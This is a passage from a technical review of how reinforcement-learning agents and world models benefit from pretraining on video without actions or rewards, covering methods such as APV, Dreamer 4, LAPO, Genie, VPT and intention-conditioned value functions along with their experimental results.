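The Dreamer agents train a world model and a policy together while they play. The world model has a latent state, a predictor for the next state, a decoder that rebuilds the frame and a predictor for the reward. The policy trains on sequences of states predicted by the world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, describes an experiment that blocked either the reward signals or the reconstruction signal from shaping the representation. The agent depended mostly on reconstruction, which needs no rewards. That is encouraging for passive learning, although DreamerV3 learns from its own play and its world model receives the actions it takes.

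Seo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Pre-Training from Videos*, moved much of this learning to video that somebody else had recorded. Their method, APV, starts with a Dreamer world model that has no actions and no reward predictor. It minimises

L = the sum over t of −ln p(oₜ | zₜ) + β·KL[ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) ]

The first term is the loss for reconstructing frame oₜ from the latent state zₜ. In the second, q is the state the model infers after seeing the frame, p is the state it predicted beforehand, and KL measures how far apart they are. With β = 1, which APV uses in pretraining, L is an upper bound on the code length of the video, up to a change of units. L is then a pure compression objective, the kind the strict hypothesis is about.

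Reward training then has to add the actions. The obvious approach is to copy the pretrained weights into an ordinary Dreamer model, which has an input for actions. Seo and colleagues tried this and it gave little gain over starting from scratch, apparently because training quickly erased what the model had learned from video. APV instead leaves the video model in place and stacks a second one on top of it:

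- The lower model turns each frame into a state zₜ, as before.
- The upper model infers its own state sₜ from the previous state, the last action and zₜ.
- A new predictor, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), learns what each action does.
- The decoder starts from its pretrained weights, and the reward predictor starts from scratch.

The policy trains only in the upper model. The weights of the lower model can still change, but the loss term that trained that model to predict its own next state is turned off.

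APV also gives the agent a small bonus for doing something new. It averages the lower model's states over five steps and measures how far the result is from the most similar stretches of earlier play. The bonus grows with this distance.

The 4,950 pretraining videos came from RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and showed ten demonstrations of each of 99 tasks from five camera angles. The agent then spent 500 episodes learning each of six tasks from Meta-world, a different simulator. The robot and its surroundings there look quite unlike those in the videos. The agent's overall success rate was 95.4 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for DreamerV2, the agent it was built on. On a lever-pulling task, it succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time, while DreamerV2 never succeeded.

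Part of that gain came from the bonus, which also helped an agent that had not been pretrained on video. Without the bonus, the pretrained agent's success rate was still more than 10 per cent above DreamerV2's. The stacked design without video or the bonus did about as well as DreamerV2. When Seo and colleagues transferred only the image encoder and decoder, the agent learned more slowly than with the whole model, so transferring the predictor helped.

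RLBench videos even helped simulated robots learn to walk and hop, though videos of a three-legged walking robot helped more. This is the best evidence so far for the strict hypothesis, because APV is trained purely to compress video, the videos come from another domain, and the agent then needs less practice. The conditions were still favourable, since the videos came from a clean simulator and showed scripted robots doing their tasks well.

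Pretraining worked less well on real video. Seo and colleagues used Something-Something, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. When they pretrained on all 159,000 clips, the model fitted them poorly and its predictions were blurred. The model could fit a subset of 1,500 clips, but an agent pretrained on that subset struggled to beat one without pretraining.

### Separating the scene from the motion

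Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *Pre-training Contextualized World Models with In-the-wild Videos for Reinforcement Learning*. They thought the model was using up its capacity on wallpaper, clothing and lighting, leaving little for movement. Their ContextWM picks a random frame from each clip and sends it directly to the decoder through a separate encoder. The decoder can copy the scene's appearance from that frame, so the latent state only needs to describe what changes.

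With this separation, a latent state that describes only change may leave out a robot arm's target, which usually stands still, and the policy's only input is the latent state. Wu and colleagues rely on reward prediction to bring such information into the latent state, since the reward can't be predicted without it. Because the exploration bonus keeps changing and can obscure the task reward, they added a second reward predictor trained on the task reward alone. Passive pretraining doesn't include reward prediction, so nothing trains the model to store a motionless target until reward training begins.

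Wu and colleagues compared ContextWM with a plain world model like APV's on the same six Meta-world tasks, with both models pretrained on Something-Something. The plain model hardly benefited from the video, and its advantage over DreamerV2 came mainly from the exploration bonus. ContextWM clearly benefited and beat the plain model on five of the six tasks. Pretraining also helped ContextWM learn faster in locomotion tasks with randomised graphics and in a driving simulator, although it only slightly outperformed the plain model in driving.

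More video, or more relevant video, did not always help:

- Pretraining on 1,500 clips worked almost as well as on the full set of 193,000. Wu and colleagues suggest that the clips, although varied in appearance, contain few distinct kinds of motion.
- Simulated RLBench videos were better than real ones for Meta-world.
- Over 120 hours of real driving video were no better for the driving task than people handling objects.
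- Human3.6M, a set of laboratory recordings of people in motion, made agents learn locomotion worse than they did from scratch.

Television has the variety that Human3.6M lacks, but these results don't suggest that simply adding hours of it would do much good.

### Separating the limbs from the body

A person and a one-legged hopping robot move differently, so a model of whole-body human motion may be of little use to the robot. Wang, Lin and colleagues address this mismatch in *Local Motion Matters* (July 2026) by looking at small patches of movement. They reason that an arm swinging upwards looks much the same whatever body it is attached to.

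Their method, DRP, first computes how every pixel moves between frames. It then finds the people in the video, tracks points on them and cuts out the motion around each point. An encoder learns to fill in hidden patches of this motion from the visible ones. A world model receives a summary of all the patches as a latent action, a code inferred from video that replaces the unrecorded action. During reward training, an adapter connects this world model to a second one that receives the robot's real actions.

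DRP and ContextWM both pretrained on Something-Something. DRP scored 681 to ContextWM's 595 at making a simulated walker run, and 796 to 634 at making a simulated hopping robot stand. DRP also learned to turn a dial in Meta-world, which ContextWM had failed to learn. A version of DRP that summarised the motion of the whole image did no better than ContextWM, which supports the argument for local patches.

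Wang and colleagues also removed the pretrained predictor from each method to see how much it contributed. DRP's scores fell by 10 and 11 per cent. The evidence that its predictor helped is clearer on the walker, where the drop of 68 points exceeded the standard deviation of about 40, than on the hopper, where the drop was 88 points and the standard deviation over 100. ContextWM's scores fell by 1.5 and 0.9 per cent, far less than the variation between runs, so its predictor contributed almost nothing on these tasks. Its benefit from video must have come mainly from other parts, such as the image encoder. APV's predictor clearly mattered, but it had learned from videos of robot arms and was then used on another robot arm.

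DRP also relies on more than compression. It uses existing networks to estimate motion, outline people and track points. Outlining the people identifies in advance which movements belong to an agent, the problem that made the nine mazes impossible. This works when the agent in the video is a person, but the method would need to change for a paddle in Breakout.

### Pretrained eyes in an agent with a world model

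If the world model is the part that needs pretraining, a better image encoder may not help much. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that learn a world model. They replaced most of each agent's encoder with a frozen pretrained one, followed by one trainable linear layer. The pretrained encoders included CLIP, DINOv2, R3M, and autoencoders they had trained on images from the tasks.

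Across ten tasks in robot control, object handling and navigation, agents that learned their encoder from scratch were usually at least as sample-efficient as those with a pretrained one, and usually coped better with colours and shapes they had not seen in training. The autoencoder results are the most informative about the compression hypothesis. The autoencoders were trained on the same kinds of images that the agent would see during reward training, yet agents that used them learned no faster.

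To find the reason, Schneider and colleagues examined the world models on a task where the agent has to swing up a pendulum. Models with pretrained encoders predicted future states about as well as the others. Agents' performance correlated only weakly with errors in predicted states (−0.22, p = 0.4), but much more strongly with errors in predicted reward (−0.66, p = 0.004). In agents trained from scratch, situations with similar rewards lay close together in the latent space, while pretrained encoders tended to mix situations with high and low rewards. Training without rewards doesn't push an encoder to arrange its output by reward, and a frozen encoder can't adjust later.

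Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) replied in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by fine-tuning the encoders. They put DINOv2 and CLIP into DreamerV3 and compared freezing them, fine-tuning the last quarter of the layers, and fine-tuning all the layers. The tasks were picking up objects with a robot arm and driving on a simulated highway.

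The agents with pretrained encoders still learned no faster. Jones and colleagues counted the steps each agent needed to reach 90 per cent of its own best score. In the driving task, the median was 193,000 steps with the encoder trained from scratch and between 218,000 and 312,000 with the pretrained encoders. In the robot task, it was 729,000 from scratch and between 559,000 and 750,000 with pretraining. With three runs each, the ranges mostly overlapped, and none of the differences between learning curves was statistically significant.

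The training losses suggest why. Even from scratch, the small standard encoder learned to reconstruct the driving images within about 25,000 steps, while the part of the model that predicts what happens next took about 150,000, so learning to encode images was not what held the agent back. This fits APV's result that transferring only the encoder and decoder was worse than transferring the predictor too.

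Pretraining did help when the scene changed after training. When the table had a new texture, the agent trained from scratch did worse than random play, while the one with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 lost 28 per cent of its score. In heavy fog and darkness, the driving agent trained from scratch lost 87 per cent and the one with a frozen DINOv2 lost 33 per cent. Fully fine-tuned encoders lost most of this robustness. This is a good reason to use a pretrained encoder in a robot whose surroundings may change, but it is a different benefit from learning with less interaction with the environment.

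Neither study tests a pretrained predictor, and most of these encoders learned from still images. The studies are therefore strong evidence that generic visual features don't reduce the play an agent needs, but weak evidence against learning to predict from video.

### Planning towards a picture

All the agents described so far learned from reward, but Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used none in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by predicting the representations of hidden parts of the video, as in the earlier V-JEPA. Then they froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the representation of the next frame from the frames so far, the position of the arm and the action.

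The robot data came from people operating the arm remotely and included both failures and successes. Assran and colleagues worked out each action from the recorded change in the arm's position and gripper, so they needed no labels for the task or the reward. Without these 62 hours of data, the model could predict what a video would show next but not what a particular command would do.

To make the robot act, they show it a photograph of the result they want. The system encodes the photograph as z_g and looks for the actions a that minimise

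E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s is the arm's position, z encodes the current camera image and P is the predicted representation after the actions. The search starts with random actions, keeps those that come closest to the goal, draws new ones near them and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which had learned by imitation from over a million robot recordings and which they fine-tuned on the full collection from which the 62 hours came. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

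| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) | Octo (imitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is an impressive use of passive video, but it is hard to say how much of the success came from the video. Assran and colleagues also fine-tuned Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, on the same robot collection and planned with it in the same way, but it never managed to pick up an object and place it. So the quantity of video can't be the whole explanation. However, Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, so some of Cosmos's failures may come from considering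 fewer candidates.

The planner also needed help. To pick up and place an object, it received three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. Choosing these intermediate goals is a large part of what RL usually has to learn. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one, because the model has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image. In one test, the action the model rated best had the right direction but only about half the correct length. Replanning after every step compensates for such errors, but prediction errors still build up over long sequences, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.

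The V-JEPA 2-AC results show that a model trained mostly by watching can support control with little robot data. They don't show that such a model speeds up learning from reward, because the robot never learned from reward. Letting a policy practise inside the model might do that, but Assran and colleagues mention this only as a way to speed up planning.

### Practising inside a video model

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a policy inside a large video model. Their agent, Dreamer 4, plays Minecraft, where experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and had no access to the game until the final test.

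Training has three phases. First, a compressor learns to rebuild video frames from a short code, and a larger network learns to predict the codes of later frames. This network also receives the player's actions, or a fixed placeholder where they are unavailable, so it can train on video with or without recorded actions. Second, the network learns to imitate the recorded player by predicting their next actions, and to predict rewards, which Hafner and colleagues derived from game events such as obtaining an item. Third, the agent plays out imagined sequences inside the model and learns from the predicted rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to the policy learned by imitation. Only the small parts that choose actions and estimate values change in this phase.

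Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, or about seven episodes. No earlier agent had found diamonds by learning from this kind of recording alone. An agent that learned by imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a large model trained on images and text, made the iron pickaxe 11 per cent of the time. Practice in its world model also made Dreamer 4 reach each milestone more often and faster than imitation alone.

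When agents learned only by imitation, those that started from the world model did better than those that started from Gemma 3 or from random weights. Learning to predict video evidently helped them choose actions. But their world model had been trained with the actions for every hour of video, so the diamonds are not a result of passive learning.

Hafner and colleagues tested passive learning separately. They trained five versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of recordings, supplying actions for 0, 10, 100, 1,000 or all 2,541 of those hours. They then scored how well each version predicted 16 frames from given actions, with the version trained without actions set at 0 per cent and the version trained with all of them at 100. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53 per cent on a measure of pixel error and 75 per cent on a measure of visual structure. With 100 hours, about 4 per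 cent of the recordings, it reached 85 and 100 per cent.

The model's knowledge of what actions do also carried over to places where it had never seen any actions. Minecraft has two extra worlds, the Nether and the End, whose landscapes are quite unlike the main world's. A model given actions only in the main world, and plain video from the other two, reached 76 and 80 per cent on the same measures when tested there.

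From this, Hafner and colleagues conclude that the model gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled video. This result alone can't establish that, because every version saw all the video. A control trained on only the 100 labelled hours would show how much the other 2,441 hours add. There is some evidence of this kind for the Nether, where a model trained without any Nether video made poor predictions. The unlabelled video also came from the same game and group of players as the labelled video, which makes it much easier to learn from than television.

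The larger gap in this test is that Hafner and colleagues measured only the quality of the predicted images and trained no agent inside the models that had few action labels. Liu and Tang found on Atari that a world model can predict frames well and still get the rewards wrong, so an agent that practises in a model trained with 100 hours of actions might do nearly as well as Dreamer 4 or much worse. Training such an agent would directly test whether passive video can replace most of the labelled play.

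### Predicting frames and actions together

After its second training phase, Dreamer 4 is one network that predicts both the coming frames and the player's actions. Robotics researchers adopted the same combination in 2026, in what they call world-action models. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, such a policy doesn't need to search through possible actions. Researchers hope that video teaches it how scenes develop, so that it needs fewer demonstrations to learn which movements to make.

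The evidence that this helps is mixed. In Dreamer 4's imitation experiments, its video model was a better starting point than Gemma 3. But in Yeom and colleagues' experiment, the robot policy π0.5 did not clearly improve when it predicted video features alongside its actions. π0.5 was already a large pretrained policy, so it may have had less to gain than an agent that starts with little knowledge.

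In both cases the policy learned from people's demonstrations, so the benefit might not carry over to learning from reward. On Atari, video features gave agents an advantage on unfamiliar games when they copied an expert, but not when they learned from reward.

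## Objectives designed to recover missing actions and goals

Passive data lacks the actions that led from each observation to the next and the rewards that show which outcomes are worth reaching, both of which RL depends on. APV adds actions only during reward training, and Dreamer 4 takes them from the labelled part of its recordings. Other methods try to infer the missing actions or goals from the video.

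Researchers who design objectives to recover missing actions or goals still train on passive video, but they choose the objective because they expect an agent to need that information. Success would therefore support only the weak hypothesis, not the strict one.

### Inferring an action from two frames

An inverse dynamics model normally learns from recorded actions, so passive data gives it no target. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, get around this by training an inverse model together with a forward model. In their method, LAPO (latent action policies), the inverse model I sees the frames before and after an unknown action, plus one earlier frame, and outputs a latent action z. The forward model F sees only the earlier frames and z, and has to predict the frame after the action:

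zₜ = I(xₜ₋₁, xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

L = ‖F(xₜ₋₁, xₜ, zₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖²

Both networks train on this loss. The forward model receives information from the next frame only through zₜ, so the inverse model has to encode something useful in it. If zₜ had unlimited room, the inverse model could copy the whole next frame into it, and the loss would fall to zero without either network learning how the game works. Schmidt and Jiang therefore add a bottleneck, vector quantisation, which replaces zₜ with the nearest entry in a limited list of learned codes.

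In Breakout, two successive frames show the ball's velocity, so the forward model can predict most of the next frame from them. It can't predict whether the player will move the paddle left, move it right or leave it alone. Specifying which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. If the code is limited to about two bits, the best use of them is to describe the paddle's movement. The code then works as a label for the action, even though the model was never given the joystick input.

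This is still close to compression, because zₜ is a short description of what can't be predicted from the past. Schmidhuber's 1991 system also passed on only the inputs its predictor had failed to predict. But Schmidt and Jiang made the code small so that it would behave like an action, and they use it as one in the next stage. The inverse model labels every step of the same videos with a latent action, and a policy π learns to predict these labels from the current frame by minimising ‖π(xₜ) − zₜ‖². The policy then imitates the player in the video, but it outputs a code that the game can't take as input. The last stage learns to translate the code into real actions, either from a few labelled examples or by playing the game.

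Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels. For each game, they recorded about 8 million frames of play by an expert agent and hid the actions. The pretrained policy then trained on 4 million frames of its own play. Its image layers stayed frozen, and its last layers learned both from reward, through PPO, and from the pairs of real and latent actions that came up during play. Averaged over the 16 games, the pretrained agent reached the expert's level, while PPO from scratch reached 44 per cent of it. The pretrained agent outperformed the expert in nine games.

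A decoder trained on fewer than 256 labelled steps, with no play, matched a PPO agent trained for 4 million frames. With more labels, its scores levelled off below those of agents that could play. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because the same latent action can stand for different real actions in different situations, and a decoder that receives only the latent action can't distinguish them.

In Maze and Miner, the latent actions formed clusters that closely matched the true actions. The clusters were more fragmented in games such as CoinRun and Jumper, where the view follows the player. Each step in these games reveals part of the level that no earlier frame showed. The forward model can get this information only from the latent action, which therefore has to encode scenery as well as the move.

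The agent needed much less play, but the videos showed an expert playing the same game, so a policy copied from them already favored good moves. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from imitation, and it's unclear how much comes from learning how the game works. The experiment also doesn't show how an encoder trained by plain prediction on the same videos would have done, because the main baselines were PPO from scratch and an older latent-action method that collapsed in several games.

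### Latent actions inside a world model

A latent action can also stand in for the missing action input of a world model. *Become a Proficient Player with Limited Data through Watching Pure Videos* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues) pretrains an encoder and a dynamics network this way. Its method, FICC (forward-inverse cycle consistency), has a loss much like LAPO's. LAPO keeps a policy and translates its latent actions into real ones, whereas FICC keeps the dynamics network and learns which latent action each real action corresponds to, so that an agent can use the network to plan. The agent learns from the video how the game behaves but still has to learn from reward what to do, which is closer to Carmack's plan than copying a player is.

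Ye and colleagues gave their agent 50,000 steps per Atari game, which is half the Atari 100k allowance and a little under an hour of play. The agent reached a mean human-normalised score of 1.184 and a median of 0.360. They report that these scores are 85.6 and 65.1 per cent higher than those of EfficientZero, the same kind of agent trained from scratch, which implies scores of about 0.64 and 0.22 for EfficientZero. The agent's mean is more than three times its median, so a few games must account for much of the mean.

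Despite the paper's title, the agent watched recordings of DQN agents, not people. The project's code, YeWR's *FICC*, takes these recordings from the Atari replay dataset and pretrains on one game at a time. The result is therefore good evidence that watching a game reduces the play needed to learn that game, but it doesn't show that knowledge carries over from one game to another.

APV adds an action input to a world model that was pretrained without one. *PreLAR* (2024) argues that leaving actions out of pretraining limits how much it can help. Its world model is pretrained with action codes inferred from each pair of neighbouring frames. During reward training, an encoder turns the real actions into codes of the same kind, so the model's input format doesn't change. *AdaWorld* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likewise includes latent actions in the pretraining of a video world model so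 that it can adapt to a new environment with little interaction.

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, used a much broader collection of video, 30,000 hours from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games, which they found online by keyword and then filtered. Their latent action has only eight possible values, or three bits per frame. A dynamics model with 10.1 billion weights predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the latent action. After training, a person can give the model a picture, even a hand-drawn sketch, and then play by choosing a number from 0 to 7 at each step. Nobody knows in advance what each number does, but its effect stays the same from one picture to the next.

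Bruce and colleagues also found that compressing the frames first can harm the latent actions. Genie has a separate compressor that turns frames into tokens, and in one experiment they inferred the latent actions from these tokens instead of from the raw pixels. On platform games, the generated video looked slightly better, but the actions had less influence on it. A measure of how much the video changes when random codes replace the inferred ones fell from 1.91 to 1.33. They suggest that the compressor may have lost some information about movement.

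"Genie: Generative Interactive Environments" tests whether the codes help an agent act in CoinRun, a Procgen game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data. The frozen latent action model labelled videos of an expert with codes, and a policy learned to predict them. With 200 expert samples for translating codes into real actions, the policy solved as many levels as one trained directly on the expert's actions. The translation doesn't depend on the current frame, so the policy must have learned the skill from the videos.

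Genie's transfer is stronger than LAPO's because its latent actions came from other games. But the policy imitated an expert and never learned from reward. Bruce and colleagues hope that agents will one day train inside a model like Genie. Genie itself was far too slow for this. It generated about one frame per second, and at that speed LAPO's 4 million frames would take 46 days. Its memory also covered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play.

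### Labelling video with real actions

If a few real action labels are available, a simpler approach is to train an ordinary inverse dynamics model on them, use it to guess the actions in all the other videos, and then train a policy to copy the guessed actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this for Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*.

They paid contractors to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. The inverse model trained on 1,962 hours of this play and could look at frames on both sides of the moment in question. On new recordings by contractors, it got 90.6 per cent of key presses right and explained 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues then searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. A classifier removed segments with channel logos, the player's face or the wrong game mode, which left about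 70,000 hours. The inverse model labelled these, and a policy with half a billion weights learned to predict the labels from past frames alone, by minimising

L = − the sum over t of ln π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the guessed action.

Training the policy directly on the contractors' play would have skipped a step, but on the same data the inverse model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a policy trained to copy the player. The inverse model is given the frames before and after an action, so it can identify a jump from a player being on the ground in one frame and in the air in the next. A policy has to predict the jump beforehand, which depends on what the player intends to do. Baker and colleagues found little further benefit from labelled play beyond about 100 hours.

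The copied policy could chop down trees, turn the wood into planks, and occasionally make a crafting table. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

Agents were then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes. They received a reward for each item along the way, such as logs, planks, a wooden pickaxe and iron. Training lasted about 1.3 million episodes and included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. An agent that started from random weights earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the VPT model reached a reward of about 13 and learned every step up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, but not how to smelt the iron.

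The random agent's problem was exploration. Even when facing a tree, an agent must attack 60 times in a row to collect a single log. One that attacks at random half the time would do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so it almost never finds the first reward.

The best results came from a model that Baker and colleagues fine-tuned on videos of players' opening minutes in a new world before reinforcement learning. It reached a reward of 25, made an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 per cent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that players consistently make crafting tables and simple tools in the opening minutes. A policy that copies these players therefore reaches the first rewards often enough to learn from them.

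VPT is the clearest case so far in which video made a task learnable that reward alone could not teach. Learning still took 1.3 million episodes, which amount to more than 20 years of play. The method mainly gives the agent a habit of doing what people do, which leads it to rewards that random moves would never reach. Baker and colleagues suggest that generative video models and contrastive methods would only give a better representation, without steering the agent towards useful behaviour, but they did not test any.

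Latent actions are most useful when real action labels are scarce. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) compared LAPO with VPT-style labelling on Procgen, using 2.6 million unlabelled transitions for both. LAPO tended to fall behind when many labels were available, as did a variant that trains its decoder on the inverse model instead of on the policy.

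An agent can also collect the labels it needs by playing. In *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions*, the agent repeatedly uses its own play to improve the latent actions, then imitates the video again with the improved actions. On 24 of 28 tasks, this was more sample-efficient than both earlier ways of imitating video and RL agents that received the game's rewards. The method relies on videos of the task itself.

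### When something else is moving

In LAPO's test games, the player's move explains most of what the forward model can't predict. The lower bound for exogenous noise implies that latent actions can fail when the background moves too. For example, suppose a robot's leg changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each, while camera shake changes 3,000 pixels by 0.1 each. Leaving out the leg adds 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the squared prediction error, and leaving out the shake adds 3,000 × 0.1² = 30. If the latent action can encode only one, training will store the shake because that reduces the error more.

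Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested LAPO on four control tasks in which simulated bodies run, hop or walk. They recorded 5,000 episodes of each task with distractors: natural video playing in the background, a shaking camera and changes in the agent's colour. They scored LAPO's policies against a policy trained to copy all the true actions. With distractors, LAPO did worse than a policy trained only to copy the few labelled episodes used for LAPO's decoder.

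Nikulin and colleagues let the inverse model look up to ten frames ahead, predicted representations instead of pixels, randomly shifted and rotated the images, and enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. Together these changes made the latent actions eight times better, measured by how well a linear probe could recover the true actions. The policies improved only about twofold and were still barely better than copying the labelled episodes. A probe can recover the true action from a code that also describes the background, but a policy has to predict the entire code, including the parts unrelated to the agent.

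The result casts doubt on the narrow bottleneck. Schmidt and Jiang found that vector quantisation was important on Procgen, whereas Nikulin and colleagues found that it made latent actions worse, even with a still background. One difference is that Procgen's actions are discrete and the control tasks' are continuous. But Nikulin and colleagues think the problem is more general. In their view, when the background moves, the inverse model tends to use a narrow code to store the background, because that often explains more of the change than the action does. They advise against quantisation for real-world video.

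Nikulin and colleagues' remedy is to use some real actions from the start. LAPO already needs a few labels at the end to translate its codes, so they used the same labels earlier to train the latent actions to predict the true ones. With 128 labelled episodes, about 2.5 per cent of the data, the policy scored 0.44, where 1 is the score of a policy trained to copy all the true actions. It beat every baseline on all four tasks. It also performed better on new backgrounds than an inverse model trained on the labels alone, probably because it was trained on far more varied video.

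However, when the video showed three of the bodies and the test used the fourth, the supervised method did no better than a policy trained from scratch to imitate the labelled episodes. Nikulin and colleagues also trained decoders to rebuild the frames from the representations. The rebuilt frames showed the backgrounds quite clearly, whereas an inverse model trained on true actions had discarded them. All these tests measured imitation, and the team tuned the latent-action methods using the true actions, which a real user would not have.

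Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OnlyAct*, proposed starting from an existing video model. They feed two consecutive frames to V-JEPA 2 as a tiny clip and treat the output as the action code. A linear probe recovered more about the action from this output than from latent-action models trained on the same data, even though V-JEPA 2 had not been adapted for this. But the output also contained more information about the scene, and the quality of its action information varied a lot between kinds of video. Yeom and colleagues found that frozen V-JEPA 2 features did not reliably reveal a robot's actions on new tasks.

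OnlyAct trains small add-on layers with a contrastive objective to remove scene information from the encoder's codes. An optical-flow network marks the moving pixels, and the method cuts these out and pastes them at a new position on another scene's background. It trains the encoder to give the original and the copy similar codes. It also trains the encoder to give different codes to two moments of the same video, which share a background but usually show different actions. If the camera moves, the method can't cut out the moving part, so it uses a recoloured copy. Li and colleagues report that the adapted codes contained more action information than earlier latent actions on almost all of 13 datasets, ten of which were new to the encoder, without containing more scene information.

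OnlyAct avoids the narrow bottleneck, but it still cannot distinguish the agent from other moving things. When the camera is still, a goose crossing the picture would count as moving pixels, just as a robot arm would. The method also needs some labelled data before an agent can control the model with its own actions. Li and colleagues tested it on probes and generated video but did not train an agent on reward.

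### Replacing rewards with intentions

Recovering the actions shows what the players did, but an agent also needs to know how promising a situation is for its own task. In RL, the value function does this by estimating the return. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, train something similar on passive data, where there are neither rewards nor actions. In place of the reward, they use an outcome, which is any state s₊ that the agent might reach. In place of the action, they use an intention z, a goal that an agent might pursue. Each intention has its own made-up reward, r_z(s), and the agent is assumed to pursue it as well as possible. The intention-conditioned value function (ICVF) is

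V(s, s₊, z) = the expected sum over t of γᵗ · (1 if sₜ = s₊, otherwise 0)

for an agent that starts in s and pursues z. It counts future visits to s₊, with later visits counting less.

Take three rooms in a row, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. An agent in A that wants to go to C and stay there is in A now, in B after one step and in C from the second step on. Its expected counts are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1 for C. If a later task gives a reward of 2 in B and 1 in C, the return is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 8.1 = 9.9. The same counts give the return for any other reward:

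Vᵣ(s, z) = the sum over s₊ of r(s₊) · V(s, s₊, z)

An ICVF therefore contains the value of every possible reward for an agent with intention z, before anyone has chosen a reward.

For a fixed intention, the counts form a table with a row for each starting state and a column for each outcome. Let P_z be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Its t-th power gives the probabilities after t steps, so the whole table is

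M_z = I + γP_z + γ²P_z² + … = (I − γP_z)⁻¹

To read one entry from the table, one multiplies it on the left by a list that picks out the row for s and on the right by a list that picks out the column for s₊. The entry is therefore a product of three factors, which depend on the state, the intention and the outcome respectively. Real games have far too many states for such a table, so Ghosh and colleagues keep the three-part form and train networks to produce much smaller factors:

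V(s, s₊, z) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ · T(z) · ψ(s₊)

Here φ(s) and ψ(s₊) are lists of d numbers and T(z) is a d × d matrix. A later agent keeps only the encoder φ.

Putting this into the formula for the return gives

Vᵣ(s, z) ≈ φ(s)ᵀ · [ T(z) · the sum over s₊ of r(s₊) · ψ(s₊) ]

The part in square brackets does not depend on s, so the value of any state is a weighted sum of the d numbers in φ(s). Whatever the reward is, the agent needs to find only d weights. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the squared errors of the approximation add up to at most ε over all states and outcomes, then some choice of weights keeps the sum of squared errors in value to at most ε · Σ r(s₊)². For a task with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, this bound is ε. The guarantee covers only the intentions in the training set. Schneider and colleagues had found that pretrained encoders often fail to separate high-reward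 situations from low-reward ones, and φ directly addresses this problem.

### Learning values without actions

An ordinary value-learning method compares the actions available in a state and follows the best one. Passive video shows only one step from each state, with no label. Ghosh and colleagues ask instead whether the recorded step from s to s′ is one that an agent with intention z would have wanted to take:

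A = r_z(s) + γ · V(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z)

V(s, z, z) is the model's current estimate of how well an agent in s will do at its own goal z. If A is positive, the step brought the agent closer to the goal than the model had expected. The loss then moves the estimate for s towards the estimate for s′:

L = w · ( V(s, s₊, z) − [1 if s = s₊, otherwise 0] − γ · V_target(s′, s₊, z) )²

V_target is a slowly updated copy of the model. The weight w is 0.9 if A is zero or positive and 0.1 if A is negative, so steps that help the intention count nine times as much as steps that don't.

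In the three rooms, a recorded step from B to C gets the high weight when z is "reach C" and the low weight when z is "reach A". Training draws both the goal and the outcome at random from the recordings, so a single step can teach the model about many goals, including ones that nobody in the video had. Plain prediction learns only what the recorded players tended to do next.

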